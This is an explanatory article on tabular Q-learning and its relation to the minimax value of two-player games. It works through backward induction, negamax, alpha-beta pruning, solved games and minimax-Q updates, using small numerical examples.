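# Tabular Q-learning and the minimax value of a game

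## Two-player games, payoffs and the minimax value

Tabular Q-learning and minimax computation are two ways of finding out how good each move in a game is. In Q-learning, a method from reinforcement learning, a program plays many games, keeps a table with one estimated payoff for every move in every position, and corrects an entry each time it plays that move. Minimax computation, which comes from game theory, uses the rules of the game to work back from the final positions to the opening, finding the payoff that each side can guarantee against perfect play. Both methods derive the value of a position from the values of the positions that can follow it. Depending on the game and how the program is trained, the Q-learning table can settle on exactly the minimax values, settle on different values, or keep changing indefinitely.

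The minimax values are a natural standard of comparison because they depend only on the rules, not on the players or the number of games played.

### The parts of a game

A *state* is a position and the player whose turn it is. In tic-tac-toe, the empty board with X to move is a state with nine available *moves*, one for each square. *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) defines a *ply* as one move by one player, so a game of tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine plies.

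A *payoff* is the number a player receives during or at the end of a game. In tic-tac-toe, players receive a payoff only at the end, usually 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. This scoring makes tic-tac-toe a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so X's payoff also determines O's. A negotiation that can leave both sides better off is not zero-sum.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing a move in each state. "Take the centre if it is free, otherwise the first free square in reading order" is a complete policy for tic-tac-toe, though a poor one. A policy may also choose moves at random, which matters most in games where both players move at once.

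The *game tree* shows every possible continuation from the opening. The opening state is the root, each move is a branch to a new state, and the final states are the leaves. Each path from root to leaf is one complete game.

The *expected value* of an uncertain payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For example, a payoff that is 10 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise has an expected value of 2.5. The *discount factor*, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a payoff once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a payoff of 10 two steps away counts as 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 1, delay does not reduce a payoff, so a win in five plies is worth the same as a win in nine.

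### An example game

Two players, Max and Min, play a game of two plies. Max chooses L or R. Min sees the choice and replies, and the game ends with a payment from Min to Max.

| Max's move | Min's reply | Payoff to Max | Payoff to Min |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | a | 3 | −3 |
| L | b | 5 | −5 |
| R | c | 0 | 0 |
| R | d | 10 | −10 |

We find the game's value by working backwards from the last move. After L, Min can choose a payoff of 3 or 5, and will choose 3. After R, Min can choose 0 or 10, and will choose 0. L is therefore worth 3 to Max and R is worth 0, so Max plays L and the value of the game is 3.

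This procedure is called *backward induction*, and the number it assigns to a state is the state's *minimax value*. The largest payoff in the table, the 10 at d, does not affect the result because Min can always avoid it, so the game would still be worth 3 if that payoff were 1,000.

### The recursion

The same steps work for any game in which the players take turns, both see the whole position, and play must end. Write V(s) for the minimax value of state s, counted as a payoff to Max. Then:

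- if the game is over in s, V(s) is Max's payoff;
- if Max is to move in s, V(s) is the largest of the values V(s′), where s′ runs over the states one move away;
- if Min is to move in s, V(s) is the smallest of those values.

A program to compute the minimax value takes a few lines, since it can call itself on each following state and keep the largest result on Max's turn or the smallest on Min's. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) prints one and runs it on a tree where Max has three moves and Min has three replies to each. The payoffs at the leaves are 6, 1 and 2 after the first move, 3, 4 and 2 after the second, and 1, 6 and 5 after the third. Min would choose the smallest payoff after each move, which gives 1, 2 and 1. Max therefore plays the second move, even though the other two could each lead to a 6, and the value of the tree is 2.

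Some games also pay out along the way, discount the future or involve dice. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, write the recursion in a form that covers all of these. In a state where Max moves,

V(s) = max over moves a of [ R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s,a,s′) · V(s′) ],

and in a state where Min moves the same expression has a minimum in place of the maximum. Here R(s,a) is the immediate payoff to Max when the player to move makes move a in state s, and P(s,a,s′) is the probability that the move leads to s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, so it is the expected value of whatever comes next. Without dice, each move leads to a single state with probability 1, and the sum shrinks to V(s′). If γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution even for a game that can go on for ever. A game that must end does not need the discount.

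Having two rules, one for each player, is a nuisance in proofs and in code. The *negamax* convention removes it by scoring every state for the player whose turn it is. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025), in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*, derive it from the identity min(x, y) = −max(−x, −y): picking the smallest number is the same as flipping all the signs, picking the largest, and flipping back. If W(s) is the value of s to the player to move, then in every state that is not final

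W(s) = max over moves of −W(s′).

W equals V in states where Max moves and −V in states where Min moves. In the example game, it would be Max's turn again after Min's reply, so the leaves keep their values of 3, 5, 0 and 10. The state after L is worth max(−3, −5) = −3 to Min, and the state after R is worth max(0, −10) = 0. At the root, Max compares −(−3) = 3 with 0 and gets 3, as before.

With immediate payoffs and a discount, the equation becomes W(s) = max over moves of [ R(s,a) − γ · W(s′) ], where R now means the payoff to the player who moves. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses this version and treats the result of the game as a payoff that arrives with the last move. With γ = 0.9, L in the example would be worth 2.7 to Max instead of 3, because Min's reply comes one step after Max's choice.

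The minus sign represents the change of turn, so the formula is correct only when the turn changes. In Othello, a player with no legal placement must pass. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly Solved*, counts this forced pass as a move, so the formula still holds.

### Why each side can guarantee the value

So far V(s) is only the output of a calculation. We can prove by induction that it is also what each side can guarantee. The claim is that, from any state s, Max has a policy that secures at least V(s) whatever Min does, and Min has a policy that holds Max to at most V(s) whatever Max does. The induction is on the *height* of a state, which is the largest number of plies that can still follow it.

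At height 0 the game is over and Max receives V(s), so both halves of the claim hold. For a state s of greater height, we assume the claim holds for every state of smaller height, including every state one move from s.

Suppose it is Max's turn. Max can move to the state with the largest value, which is V(s) by definition, and then follow the policy that secures that value, so Max can get at least V(s). Min can hold Max to at most V(s), because no state Max can reach is worth more than V(s) and from each of them Min has a policy that holds Max to its value. When it is Min's turn, the roles swap. Min can move to the state with the smallest value, which is now V(s), and Max can still secure at least V(s) because no state Min can reach is worth less. The claim therefore holds at height 1, then at height 2, and so on up to the opening.

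In the example, Max's policy "play L" guarantees a payoff of at least 3, since the result is either 3 or 5. Min's policy "answer L with a and R with c" guarantees a payoff of at most 3, since the result is either 3 or 0. Min's policy holds against every policy of Max's, including randomized ones, so Max cannot guarantee more than 3.

Max may receive more than the guaranteed value. For example, if Min carelessly answers L with b, Max collects 5. Takizawa states that, in general, a player who always makes a move of highest value receives at least the value of the opening against any replies, and exactly that value against the best ones.

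Littman and Szepesvári note that in turn-taking games, each player always has an optimal policy that picks a single move in each state, regardless of how the game reached that state. A table with one row per state is therefore enough to store the policy. If several moves tie for best, there is more than one optimal policy, but they all have the same value. In a game with dice, the guarantee applies to the expected payoff, so the payoff of a single unlucky game can still fall below it.

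### The cost of an exact answer

Plain backward induction visits the entire tree. If every state has b moves and every game lasts d plies, the tree has b^d final positions, so each extra ply multiplies the work by b. The example game has 4 final positions, and a game with ten moves per state and six plies has 1,000,000.

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that its possible games can be counted exactly. The players could fill the nine squares in 9! = 362,880 orders, but many games end before the board is full. Lomont (2024), in *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, found 255,168 different finished games, in a tree of 549,946 nodes. X wins just over half of those games and O about 31 per cent. These shares do not indicate the minimax value, which is a draw because the game is drawn when both sides play perfectly.

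**Storing repeated positions.** Different orders of moves often lead to the same state. If X takes the top left corner, O the centre and X the bottom right corner, the board is the same as if X had taken those corners in the opposite order. The value of a state does not depend on how the players reached it, so a program can work it out once, store it and look it up the next time. When Lomont's program skipped boards it had already seen, it examined 16,168 nodes instead of 549,946 and kept 5,478 distinct positions. Treating rotations and reflections as the same position reduced these to 765.

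Chess programmers call such a store a transposition table. How much it saves depends on the game. Plaat and colleagues found that recognising repeated positions shrank the smallest tree that a well-ordered search has to examine by a factor of about four in chess at a depth of 9 plies, and about nine in checkers at 15 plies. The saving was smaller in Othello, where one move can flip many discs, so the same moves in a different order seldom produce the same board.

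**Skipping branches that cannot affect the value.** Suppose a program works through the example game from left to right. It finds that L is worth 3, and then that reply c to R pays 0. Min can therefore hold Max to at most 0 after R, so Max will play L whatever leaf d pays, and the program need not examine d.

*Alpha-beta pruning* applies this test throughout the tree. The program carries two numbers down each branch. α is the payoff that Max can already secure, and β is the payoff to which Min can already hold Max. α starts below every possible payoff and β starts above them all. Results in Max's states can raise α, and results in Min's states can lower β. As soon as α reaches or exceeds β in a state, the program skips the remaining moves there. In the example, L raises α to 3, then reply c lowers β to 0, which ends the search.

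Escardó and Oliva (2026), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning via Monadic Continuations*, trace one of the earliest explicit descriptions of alpha-beta pruning to a 1961 memo by Hart and Edwards at MIT, and credit Knuth and Moore with developing the theory in 1975. Escardó and Oliva also prove that the pruned search returns the right answer, and they check the proof in the proof assistant Agda. They use induction on the game tree to show that a search starting with bounds α and β returns the true value if it lies strictly between the bounds, a number no greater than α if the true value is α or less, and a number no smaller than β if the true value is β or more. A search that starts with α below every possible payoff and β above every possible payoff therefore always returns the minimax value of the opening position.

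The same theorem implies that alpha-beta gives the exact value of the game but only bounds on some of the inferior moves. In the example, the search shows only that R is worth *at most* 0. That is R's exact value, but if the payoff at d were −20, R would be worth −20 and the search would still give only the bound of 0. Finding the exact value of every move in every state, for instance to check a learned table entry by entry, requires searching some of the branches that alpha-beta skips.

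How large can the saving be? The induction argument above gives the answer, because to establish the value a search has to find both guarantees. Max's guarantee needs one move in each of Max's states but every reply in each of Min's. Min's guarantee needs every move in each of Max's states but only one reply in each of Min's. Along either one, the tree branches only at every second ply, so the number of leaves is roughly the square root of b^d. The two share a single leaf, the one that perfect play reaches. If Max moves first, the smallest possible number of leaves is

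b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. Plaat gives this as the least that any method must examine, and alpha-beta attains it when the best move comes first in every state. For the example game the formula gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 leaves out of 4: a and b show that Max can get 3, and a and c show that Min need not pay more. With ten moves and six plies it gives 1,999 leaves out of 1,000,000. In the best case, then, a program can look about twice as far ahead for the same work.

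In the worst case, alpha-beta reads every leaf. The program in the example would have read all four if it had started with R. Chess and checkers programs therefore put a lot of effort into guessing the best move first, and Plaat reports that strong ones guess right in more than 90 per cent of states. Escardó and Oliva's tic-tac-toe program simply took the squares in numerical order, and it evaluated 9,335 of the 362,880 ways of filling the board, or about one in 39. Boige and colleagues calculated the average amount of computation needed on artificial game trees in which neighbouring positions have related values, as they do in real games. The amount grew with depth at the same rate for alpha-beta as for another method, Scout, but alpha-beta examined considerably more leaves on trees of realistic depth.

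### A larger solved game

Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a grid of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four, has 4,531,985,219,092 positions. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) determined whether the player to move wins, draws or loses in each of them, using plain backward induction. Böck's program first generated all the positions that can occur after each number of plies, then worked back from the full board one ply at a time, applying the negamax rule with three possible payoffs. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, drawn if no move wins but some move leads to a draw, and lost otherwise.

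The computation took 47 hours on a single processor core with 128 GB of memory. The resulting table fills 89.6 GB, about one bit for every six positions, because the program stored whole sets of positions as compressed logical formulas instead of listing them. The first player wins by starting in the centre column, which takes 41 plies against the best defence. Two of the other six opening moves lead to a draw and four lose.

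Böck's table is a *strong* solution in Takizawa's sense because it gives the value of every position that legal play can reach. A *weak* solution gives only the value of the opening position and a policy that secures it, so it can't supply the correct value for every entry of a complete table. A policy that guarantees a draw still counts as a weak solution even if it misses a win after the opponent makes a mistake. Weak solutions are feasible for much larger games. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved by computer that perfect play in Othello leads to a draw, although the game has roughly 10^28 positions.

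Chess has about 10^47 positions by Plaat's figures, far too many for either procedure unmodified. Chess programs stop the search after a limited number of plies, use a rough estimate (such as the balance of pieces) in place of the true value at the cut-off, and run the recursion from there. This gives the minimax value of a shortened game with estimated payoffs, which may be an excellent guide to good moves but guarantees nothing about the real game.

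### What exact computation requires

All of these calculations require rules that specify, for any state, whose turn it is, which moves are legal, where each move leads and what the players receive. They also require access to states that nobody has reached in play. Boige and colleagues describe these requirements for value iteration, which applies the recursion to all states at once and repeats. In a game of at most h plies, value iteration finds the exact values within h rounds, but each round must update every state and list every legal move in it. In reinforcement learning, as Littman and Szepesvári describe it, the learner does not know the payoffs or transition probabilities in advance. It learns only from experience, which consists of a state, the move made there, the payoff that followed and the next state.

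## How a Q-learning table estimates expected payoffs

A Q-learning program uses this kind of experience to estimate what every move is worth.

### Action values and the table

The *action value* of move a in state s, written Q(s,a), is the expected payoff of making that move and then following a stated policy. The value depends on that policy, so a chess sacrifice that opens up a winning attack has a high action value if the player knows how to continue the attack, and a low one otherwise.

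The Q-value is usually written Q\*(s,a) when the policy followed after the move is the best one available. Several policies may tie for best, but *Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) notes that they all have the same Q\* values. The value of a state is the largest Q\* among its moves. A player who always picks a move with the largest Q\* plays optimally.

The *Q-table* stores an estimate of Q\* for every pair of state and legal move. In tic-tac-toe, 4,520 of the 5,478 positions are not final. These have 16,167 legal moves in total, so a complete table has that many entries. A program that plays only X needs 8,631 of them.

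A table with one value per state would be smaller, but to choose a move from it the program would have to know which state each move leads to. With action values, the program looks up the moves available in the current state and picks the one with the highest value. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes a compromise for board games, where a player knows what the board will look like after a move but not how the opponent will reply. The program can store one value for each board that its own moves produce. Different moves from different positions often produce the same board, and a plain Q-table has to learn a separate value for each of those moves. Storing one value per board reduces the number of values X needs in tic-tac-toe from 8,631 to 2,739.

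### The update

The program starts with arbitrary numbers in the table, often all zeros. Each time it makes move a in state s, it changes that one entry by Watkins's rule:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′,a′) ]

- The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old entry.
- r is the payoff that arrives immediately after the move.
- s′ is the next state in which the program has to move, and a′ runs over the legal moves there. The maximum is therefore the highest entry for s′, which serves as the current estimate of what s′ is worth. If the game is over, this term is 0.
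- γ is the discount factor.
- α is the *step size*, a number between 0 and 1.

The expression in square brackets is the *target*. The rule moves the old entry a fraction α of the way to the target. Suppose the old entry is 2, the payoff is 0, the highest entry for the next state is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is 3.4 more than the old entry, so the new entry is 2 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 3.7.

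For states where Max moves, this update is the recursion for minimax values with two substitutions. It replaces the probability-weighted sum over all possible next states with the single next state that occurred, and it replaces the next state's true value with the table's current estimate.

The program needs a separate rule for choosing its moves. A common one is to play a random move with probability ε, the *exploration rate*, and otherwise play the move with the highest entry. Without some exploration, the program might never retry a good move whose first result was bad. The proof that the table converges to Q\* requires the program to keep trying every move in every state and restricts the step sizes.

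### Learning without a model

In a page of recollections, *Turing Award 2025*, Chris Watkins traces Q-learning to a 1987 workshop where Richard Sutton shared some papers on learning by trial and error. Watkins looked for a theory to explain why Sutton's algorithm worked and found it in a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming by Bellman and Dreyfus. The book's procedures compute optimal policies exactly, but they assume all transition probabilities and payoffs are known. Watkins wondered what an animal could learn living in such a process without knowing its structure. Q-learning was the simplest of several answers in the resulting Cambridge thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989).

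Watkins's thesis included a sketch of a convergence proof. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and in 1992 he and Watkins published a proof that did.

The transition probabilities and payoffs make up a *model* of the game. Q-learning is *model-free* because its update contains no transition probabilities. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-based method as one that first estimates the model from data and then runs dynamic programming as if the estimates were correct.

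Q-learning saves memory because it doesn't store a model of the game's transitions. In *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, Chang and Bansal (2026) compare the size of a Q-table, which is the number of states times the number of moves, with the size of a full table of transition probabilities, which is the number of states squared times the number of moves. With 1,000 states and 10 moves in each, the Q-table holds 10,000 numbers and the transition table holds 10 million. The saving is smaller in games where each move can lead to only a few states, since a program doesn't need to store the zero probabilities.

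The disadvantage of plain Q-learning is that it uses each observation once and then discards it. Watkins and Dayan describe an intermediate method, in which the program records its games and repeats the updates from that record. If it repeats them without limit, with suitable step sizes, the table approaches the values that dynamic programming would compute from the frequencies in the record.

A program that plays a board game usually has the rules, but it doesn't have the probability of each reply by the opponent. Q-learning works without these probabilities.

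### Each entry is a running average

In the example game, suppose that Min answers R by flipping a coin to choose between c (payoff 0) and d (payoff 10). The game ends after Min's reply, so the target for R is the payoff. Four plays of R give payoffs of 10, 0, 0 and 10. The table below shows the Q-table entry for R, starting from 0, under two step sizes.

| Play of R | Payoff | Entry with step size 1/n | Entry with α = 0.5 |
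|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.33 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 5.625 |

The true expected payoff is 5. With step size 1/n, where n counts the plays of that move, the entry is always the ordinary average of the payoffs so far. If the average of the first n − 1 payoffs is Q and the next payoff is x, the new average is [(n − 1)Q + x]/n, which equals Q + (x − Q)/n. The program therefore needs to store only the current average and the count.

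With a constant step size, the entry is a weighted average that gives more weight to recent payoffs. After four plays with α = 0.5, the payoffs have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, from latest to earliest, and the starting value of 0 has the remaining 1/16. If the first and last payoffs are 10 and the other two are 0, the entry is 10/2 + 10/16 = 5.625.

With step size 1/n, the entry typically lies within about 0.5 of the true value after 100 plays, and the error keeps shrinking. With a constant step size of α = 0.5, the entry never settles, and after many plays of this game it is about equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. With α = 0.1, the typical error falls to about 1.1 but goes no lower.

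Sutton and Barto report that practitioners rarely use step sizes that shrink as the convergence theory requires. A constant step size gives older results less and less weight, which helps if the opponent changes how it plays. It also helps because the target of each update, except on the last move of a game, includes another table entry that is still changing.

Averaging observed results can also take less computation than calculating an exact expectation. Sutton and Barto consider a move with b equally likely next states whose values are already correct. An exact update uses all b values. If the program instead averages the values of t sampled next states, a starting error of 1 falls to about √((b − 1)/(bt)). With 1,000 possible next states, 100 samples reduce the error to about 0.1 with a tenth of the computation of an exact update.

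### How value travels back through the table

An example game has three forced moves and pays 1 after the last. With γ = 1, all three true action values are 1. All entries start at 0, α is 0.5, and the program updates each entry right after making the move.

| After play | First move | Second move | Third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

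In the first play, the targets for the first and second moves are 0 because the entries that follow them are still 0. The third move has a target of 1, so its entry rises to 0.5. In the second play, the third entry is already 0.5 when the program reaches the second move, so the second entry rises to 0.25. The first entry stays at 0 until the third play. The final payoff affects one earlier move with each play, so in a game of 40 moves the opening entry would stay at 0 for 39 plays.

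The same pattern appears on a larger grid. Watkins's recollections include a map of a half-trained table for a 500-by-500 grid, in which the learned values spread slowly outwards from the target square.

Shrinking step sizes lengthen the delay. With step size 1/n, the first entry in the three-move game is 0.62 after ten plays, compared with 0.95 for α = 0.5, because the entry is an average of all its targets, including the early ones of 0.

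**Updating in reverse.** The program can instead save the moves of a game and update their entries from last to first once the game is over. The third entry then rises to 0.5 before the program calculates the target for the second, and the second rises before the program calculates the target for the first. After one play the entries are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5, and after three they are 0.5, 0.69 and 0.875. The first entry is always two plays ahead of where it would be if the program updated in the order of play. In a chain of 40 moves, it would be 39 plays ahead.

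The gain is greater with larger steps. Chang and Bansal use a step size of 1/n for the nth update of an entry, so the first update copies the target. A single backward sweep then carries a final payoff back to the opening. They also prove that the reversed order converges to the correct values, which is not obvious because each update uses entries that the same sweep has just changed. In *Sample-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Episodic Backward Update* (2018), a program that can move left or right along a similar small chain finds the best path after five backward updates.

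*ReversedQ* (Miskala-Dinç and Prins, 2026) measured the effect of reversing the updates in a variant of Q-learning that uses several randomized tables to guide exploration. The first task was a chain of 20 states in which each move had a one in ten chance of going the wrong way. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 100, reversing the updates raised the average score over the whole training run from 22 to 44. In the second task, a "combination lock" where one wrong move ruins the game, the score rose from 10 to 22, but results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

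### Three choices of target

Q-learning is one of several methods that move an entry towards a target, and the choice of target determines what the table estimates. Suppose the program makes a move whose entry is 0 and receives no immediate payoff. In the next state it can play x, which has an entry of 4, or y, which has an entry of 1. It explores by playing y, and the game eventually ends with a payoff of 2. With α = 0.5 and γ = 1, three methods update the entry for the earlier move as follows.

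| Method | Target | Target here | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ × the highest entry in the next state | 4 | 2 |
| SARSA | r + γ × the entry of the move actually made there | 1 | 0.5 |
| Payoff averaging | the total discounted payoff up to the end of the game | 2 | 1 |

**SARSA** is named after the sequence it uses: state, action, reward, state, action. Sutton and Barto credit Rummery and Niranjan with introducing the method in 1994. Its table estimates the value of the policy the program actually follows, including the random moves.

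**Payoff averaging**, also known as the Monte Carlo method, updates each entry without using any others. In the three-move chain it would raise all three entries to 0.5 after a single play, so it avoids the problem of slow backward spread. But it can't update any entry until the game ends, and each target includes the effects of luck and mistakes in every later move. Q-learning and SARSA can use what the program learned about the next state in earlier games. If the program has already reached that state a thousand times by other routes, a new move leading to it can get a good estimate from one play.

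Methods in between use the payoffs of the next n moves and a table entry that estimates the payoffs after that. Sutton and Barto tested such methods at estimating state values in a 19-state random walk, and intermediate values of n gave smaller errors over the first ten episodes than either extreme.

**Off-policy learning.** Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning it estimates the values of one policy while the program follows another. Typically, the program learns about the policy that always picks the highest entry while its actual play includes exploration (McGill University, *Lecture 12*, 2026). In the example above, the exploratory move y did not affect Q-learning's target, because the target assumes that the program would have played x. A Q-learning program can therefore learn from random play or from records of other players' games, provided that they cover all the moves. SARSA is *on-policy*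 because it estimates the values of the policy that produces the moves.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Q-learning and SARSA with a walk along a cliff. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that a step over the edge gives −100 and sends the walker back to the start. The shortest route runs right along the edge. Q-learning learns the values of that route, but with an exploration rate of 0.1 the walker sometimes steps off. SARSA learns a longer route away from the edge and collects more reward during training. With four directions to choose from, each step along the edge has a 1 in 40 chance of being a random step over it, which lowers the expected reward by about 2.5, so a short detour is worthwhile for a walker who will keep exploring. If the exploration rate gradually falls to 0, both methods arrive at the shortest route.

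The maximum in Q-learning's target tends to pick out overestimates. Suppose a state has two moves, each with a payoff of 1 or −1 decided by a coin flip, so both are worth 0. If the program has tried each once with a step size of 1, the higher entry is 1 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4, so it averages 0.5 although the state is worth 0. Chen and colleagues note that researchers have long blamed this upward bias for some of Q-learning's inefficiency. *Double Q-learning* reduces the bias by keeping two tables, using one to pick the best move and the other to supply that move's value.

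### The opponent as part of the environment

Q-learning as described so far has one decision-maker. When the program plays a two-player game, the next state s′ is the position it faces after the opponent has replied. The transition from s to s′ therefore includes the opponent's choice as well as any dice rolls. The program treats both as chance and averages over the replies it meets.

The entry for R in the example game therefore depends on how often Min plays c and d. If Min flips a coin between them, the expected payoff is 5. If Min plays c nine times in ten, it is 1. It equals the minimax value of 0 only if Min always plays c.

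This can reverse the ranking of the moves. If Min always answers L with a but flips a coin after R, the table's values settle around 3 for L and 5 for R, so the program ranks R higher. Backward induction ranks L higher because it assumes Min will answer R with c. Watkins's update takes a maximum over the program's own moves but does not take a minimum over the opponent's.

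## Putting the opponent's move into the update

The program can add the minimum over the opponent's moves by recording Min's moves as well as Max's. The table then has an entry for every legal move in every state, whichever player is to move.

### An update after every ply

Suppose every entry counts payoffs to Max. A player makes move a in state s, Max receives an immediate payoff of r, and the game moves to state s′. The program then applies

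Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ r + γ · V(s′) ],

where V(s′) is

- 0 if the game is over;
- the largest entry for s′ if Max is to move there;
- the smallest entry for s′ if Min is to move there.

Here s′ is the position right after the move, before any reply. The rule is the same for Max's moves and Min's moves, and it differs from Watkins's rule only in checking whose turn comes next. In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Sequential Decision Making* (1996), Littman calls the method *simple minimax-Q learning*. He proves that the table converges to the minimax action values if the program keeps trying every move in every state and chooses its step sizes suitably.

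Min doesn't have to play well during training. Against the Min who flips a coin after R, a program that updates only on Max's turns learns a value of 5 for R. In the ply-by-ply version, the target for R is the smaller of the entries for c and d. If all entries start at 0, the entry for d rises towards 10 but the entry for c stays at 0, so R stays at 0. The coin affects how often each reply occurs, but not which entry is smaller once both are accurate. One program can therefore play both sides, even at random, and still learn what each move is worth against perfect play.

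The discount now applies once per ply. With γ = 0.9, a payoff loses 19 per cent of its value between one of Max's turns and the next, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A program that updates only on its own turns would need γ = 0.81 to discount at the same rate. With γ = 1 there is no discounting, so no adjustment is needed.

### Five plays of the example game

The program starts with all entries at 0 and uses α = 0.5 and γ = 1. It updates each entry right after the move, so it updates L before Min replies. Max plays L five times, and Min replies a, b, a, a, b. The entries after each play are as follows.

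| Play | Min's reply | L | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | b | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | a | 0.75 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | a | 1.5 | 2.625 | 2.5 |
| 5 | b | 2.0 | 2.625 | 3.75 |

In the first play, the entries for a and b are both 0, so the target for L is 0. The entry for a then moves halfway to its payoff of 3. In the second play, the minimum is the entry for b, which is still 0 because the program has not tried b yet, so L stays at 0. From the third play on, both replies have positive entries and L starts to rise.

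After the fourth play, the table has Min's replies in the wrong order. Its entries are 2.5 for b and 2.625 for a, so b looks better for Min, although the true values are 5 for b and 3 for a. The program has tried a three times and b only once, so the entry for a has reached seven eighths of its true value and the entry for b only half. In the fifth play, the program moves L towards the 2.5 at b and then raises b to 3.75, which puts the replies back in the right order. If Min keeps using both replies, a and L approach 3 and b approaches 5.

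This mistake was easy to correct because it made a bad reply look good. A Min who always picked the smallest entry would have played b next and seen the result. The opposite mistake, making a good reply look bad, can last. Suppose the entry for a had started at 6 and the entry for b at 0. The same Min would play b every time, b would climb to 5 without ever passing 6, and L would settle at 5 instead of 3. Min would have to explore to discover that a is better. So exploration matters for both players' moves, and a low starting entry encourages Min to try a move just as a high one encourages Max.

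### The negamax version

With the negamax convention, one formula covers both players. Each entry now counts payoffs to the player who makes the move, r is the payoff to that player, and the update is

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [ r − γ · max Q(s′,a′) ].

The maximum runs over the moves of the player whose turn it is in s′, and the minus sign converts that player's payoff into the other's. If the game is over, the second term is 0. In the example, the entries for a and b now approach Min's payoffs, −3 and −5, so the target for L approaches −max(−3, −5) = 3. Over the five plays above, L takes the same values as before, and the values for a and b are negated. *Optimistic Policy Iteration for MDPs with Acyclic Transient State Structure* (2021) describes the corresponding rule for games scored in costs, called "negamin", in which both players minimise.

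In Dots and Boxes, a player who completes a box moves again. The minus sign is then wrong because the same player moves in the next state. Anderson, Darken and Hespanha (2025), in *Zero-sum turn games using Q-learning*, handle this with a sign that is plus if the same player moves in s and s′ and minus if the turn changes. Suppose completing a box gives a reward of 1 and leaves the player to move in a position worth 2. The correct target is 1 + 2 = 3. A program that always subtracts would use 1 − 2 = −1 and learn to avoid completing boxes.

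Another way is to bundle a player's consecutive moves into one, so that turns alternate strictly. Anderson and colleagues advise against it because the number of bundled moves grows exponentially. A turn of three moves with ten choices each would have up to 1,000 bundled versions, and the table would need an entry for each.

Anderson and colleagues also prove that a table satisfying the recursion gives minimax-optimal play. Suppose every entry equals the expected value of its target, and the game is certain to end. If both players always choose a move with the highest entry, neither could do better by changing policy alone, and each policy guarantees its player the minimax value against any opponent. The update uses these targets because once the updates no longer change the table on average, it holds the minimax values.

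In many games, a position with the roles swapped is just as good for one player as the original was for the other. In chess, for example, we can swap the colours and mirror the board. Littman uses this symmetry to store entries only for positions where Max is to move. When Min is to move in s′, the program looks up the swapped position, f(s′), and uses the target r − γ · max Q(f(s′),a′). The formula printed in the thesis has a minimum here, but the symmetry Littman states just before it, Q\*(s,a) = −Q\*(f(s),a), gives a maximum.

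Sharing halves the table when every position can arise with either player to move, but it saves nothing in tic-tac-toe. The board has equal numbers of X's and O's when X is to move, and one more X when O is to move. Swapping the marks on a board where O is to move leaves one more O than X, which never happens when X is to move.

### Comparing the update with the exact backup

A *backup* recomputes the value of a move from the values of what follows it. Written for moves instead of states, the exact minimax backup is

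Q(s,a) ← R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s,a,s′) · V(s′),

where V(s′) is again the largest or smallest entry for s′, depending on whose turn it is. The ply-by-ply update differs from it in two ways.

The first difference is that the update uses one observed next state, as Watkins's rule does, instead of the average over all possible next states. In a game with dice, a small step size makes the updates average over many rolls.

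A sample can replace the average here because averaging is the last operation in the backup. The program takes the maximum or minimum in the state it reached, and the average over next states comes afterwards. The recursion for state values reverses this order, because V(s) is the largest of several averages. Sampling one outcome for each move and taking the largest value would tend to favor moves that had lucky rolls. A table of action values avoids that problem within a single backup, although its entries may still contain errors from earlier samples.

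The second difference is that the program changes one entry at a time. Exact value iteration computes every new value from the previous round's table and then replaces the whole table. A learning program updates only the entry for the move just made, using the current values of the other entries. Entries along frequently played lines can have thousands of updates while others have none.

### A step size of 1

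Without dice, the first difference vanishes, because each move has only one possible next state. With α = 1, the factor 1 − α removes the old entry, leaving

Q(s,a) ← r + γ · V(s′),

which is the exact backup. Each update is therefore one step of dynamic programming, carried out with the current table. What remains is to find out how many updates it takes to get the right answer.

Suppose also that no position can recur during a game. Littman calls such games *cycle free* and gives tic-tac-toe and Connect Four as examples, since every move uses up a space on the board. The program can then update each move's entry only after it has updated the entries for every move that could follow. A move that ends the game gets its exact payoff. Every earlier move gets a target computed from entries that are already exact, so its own entry becomes exact too, and one pass over the table solves the game.

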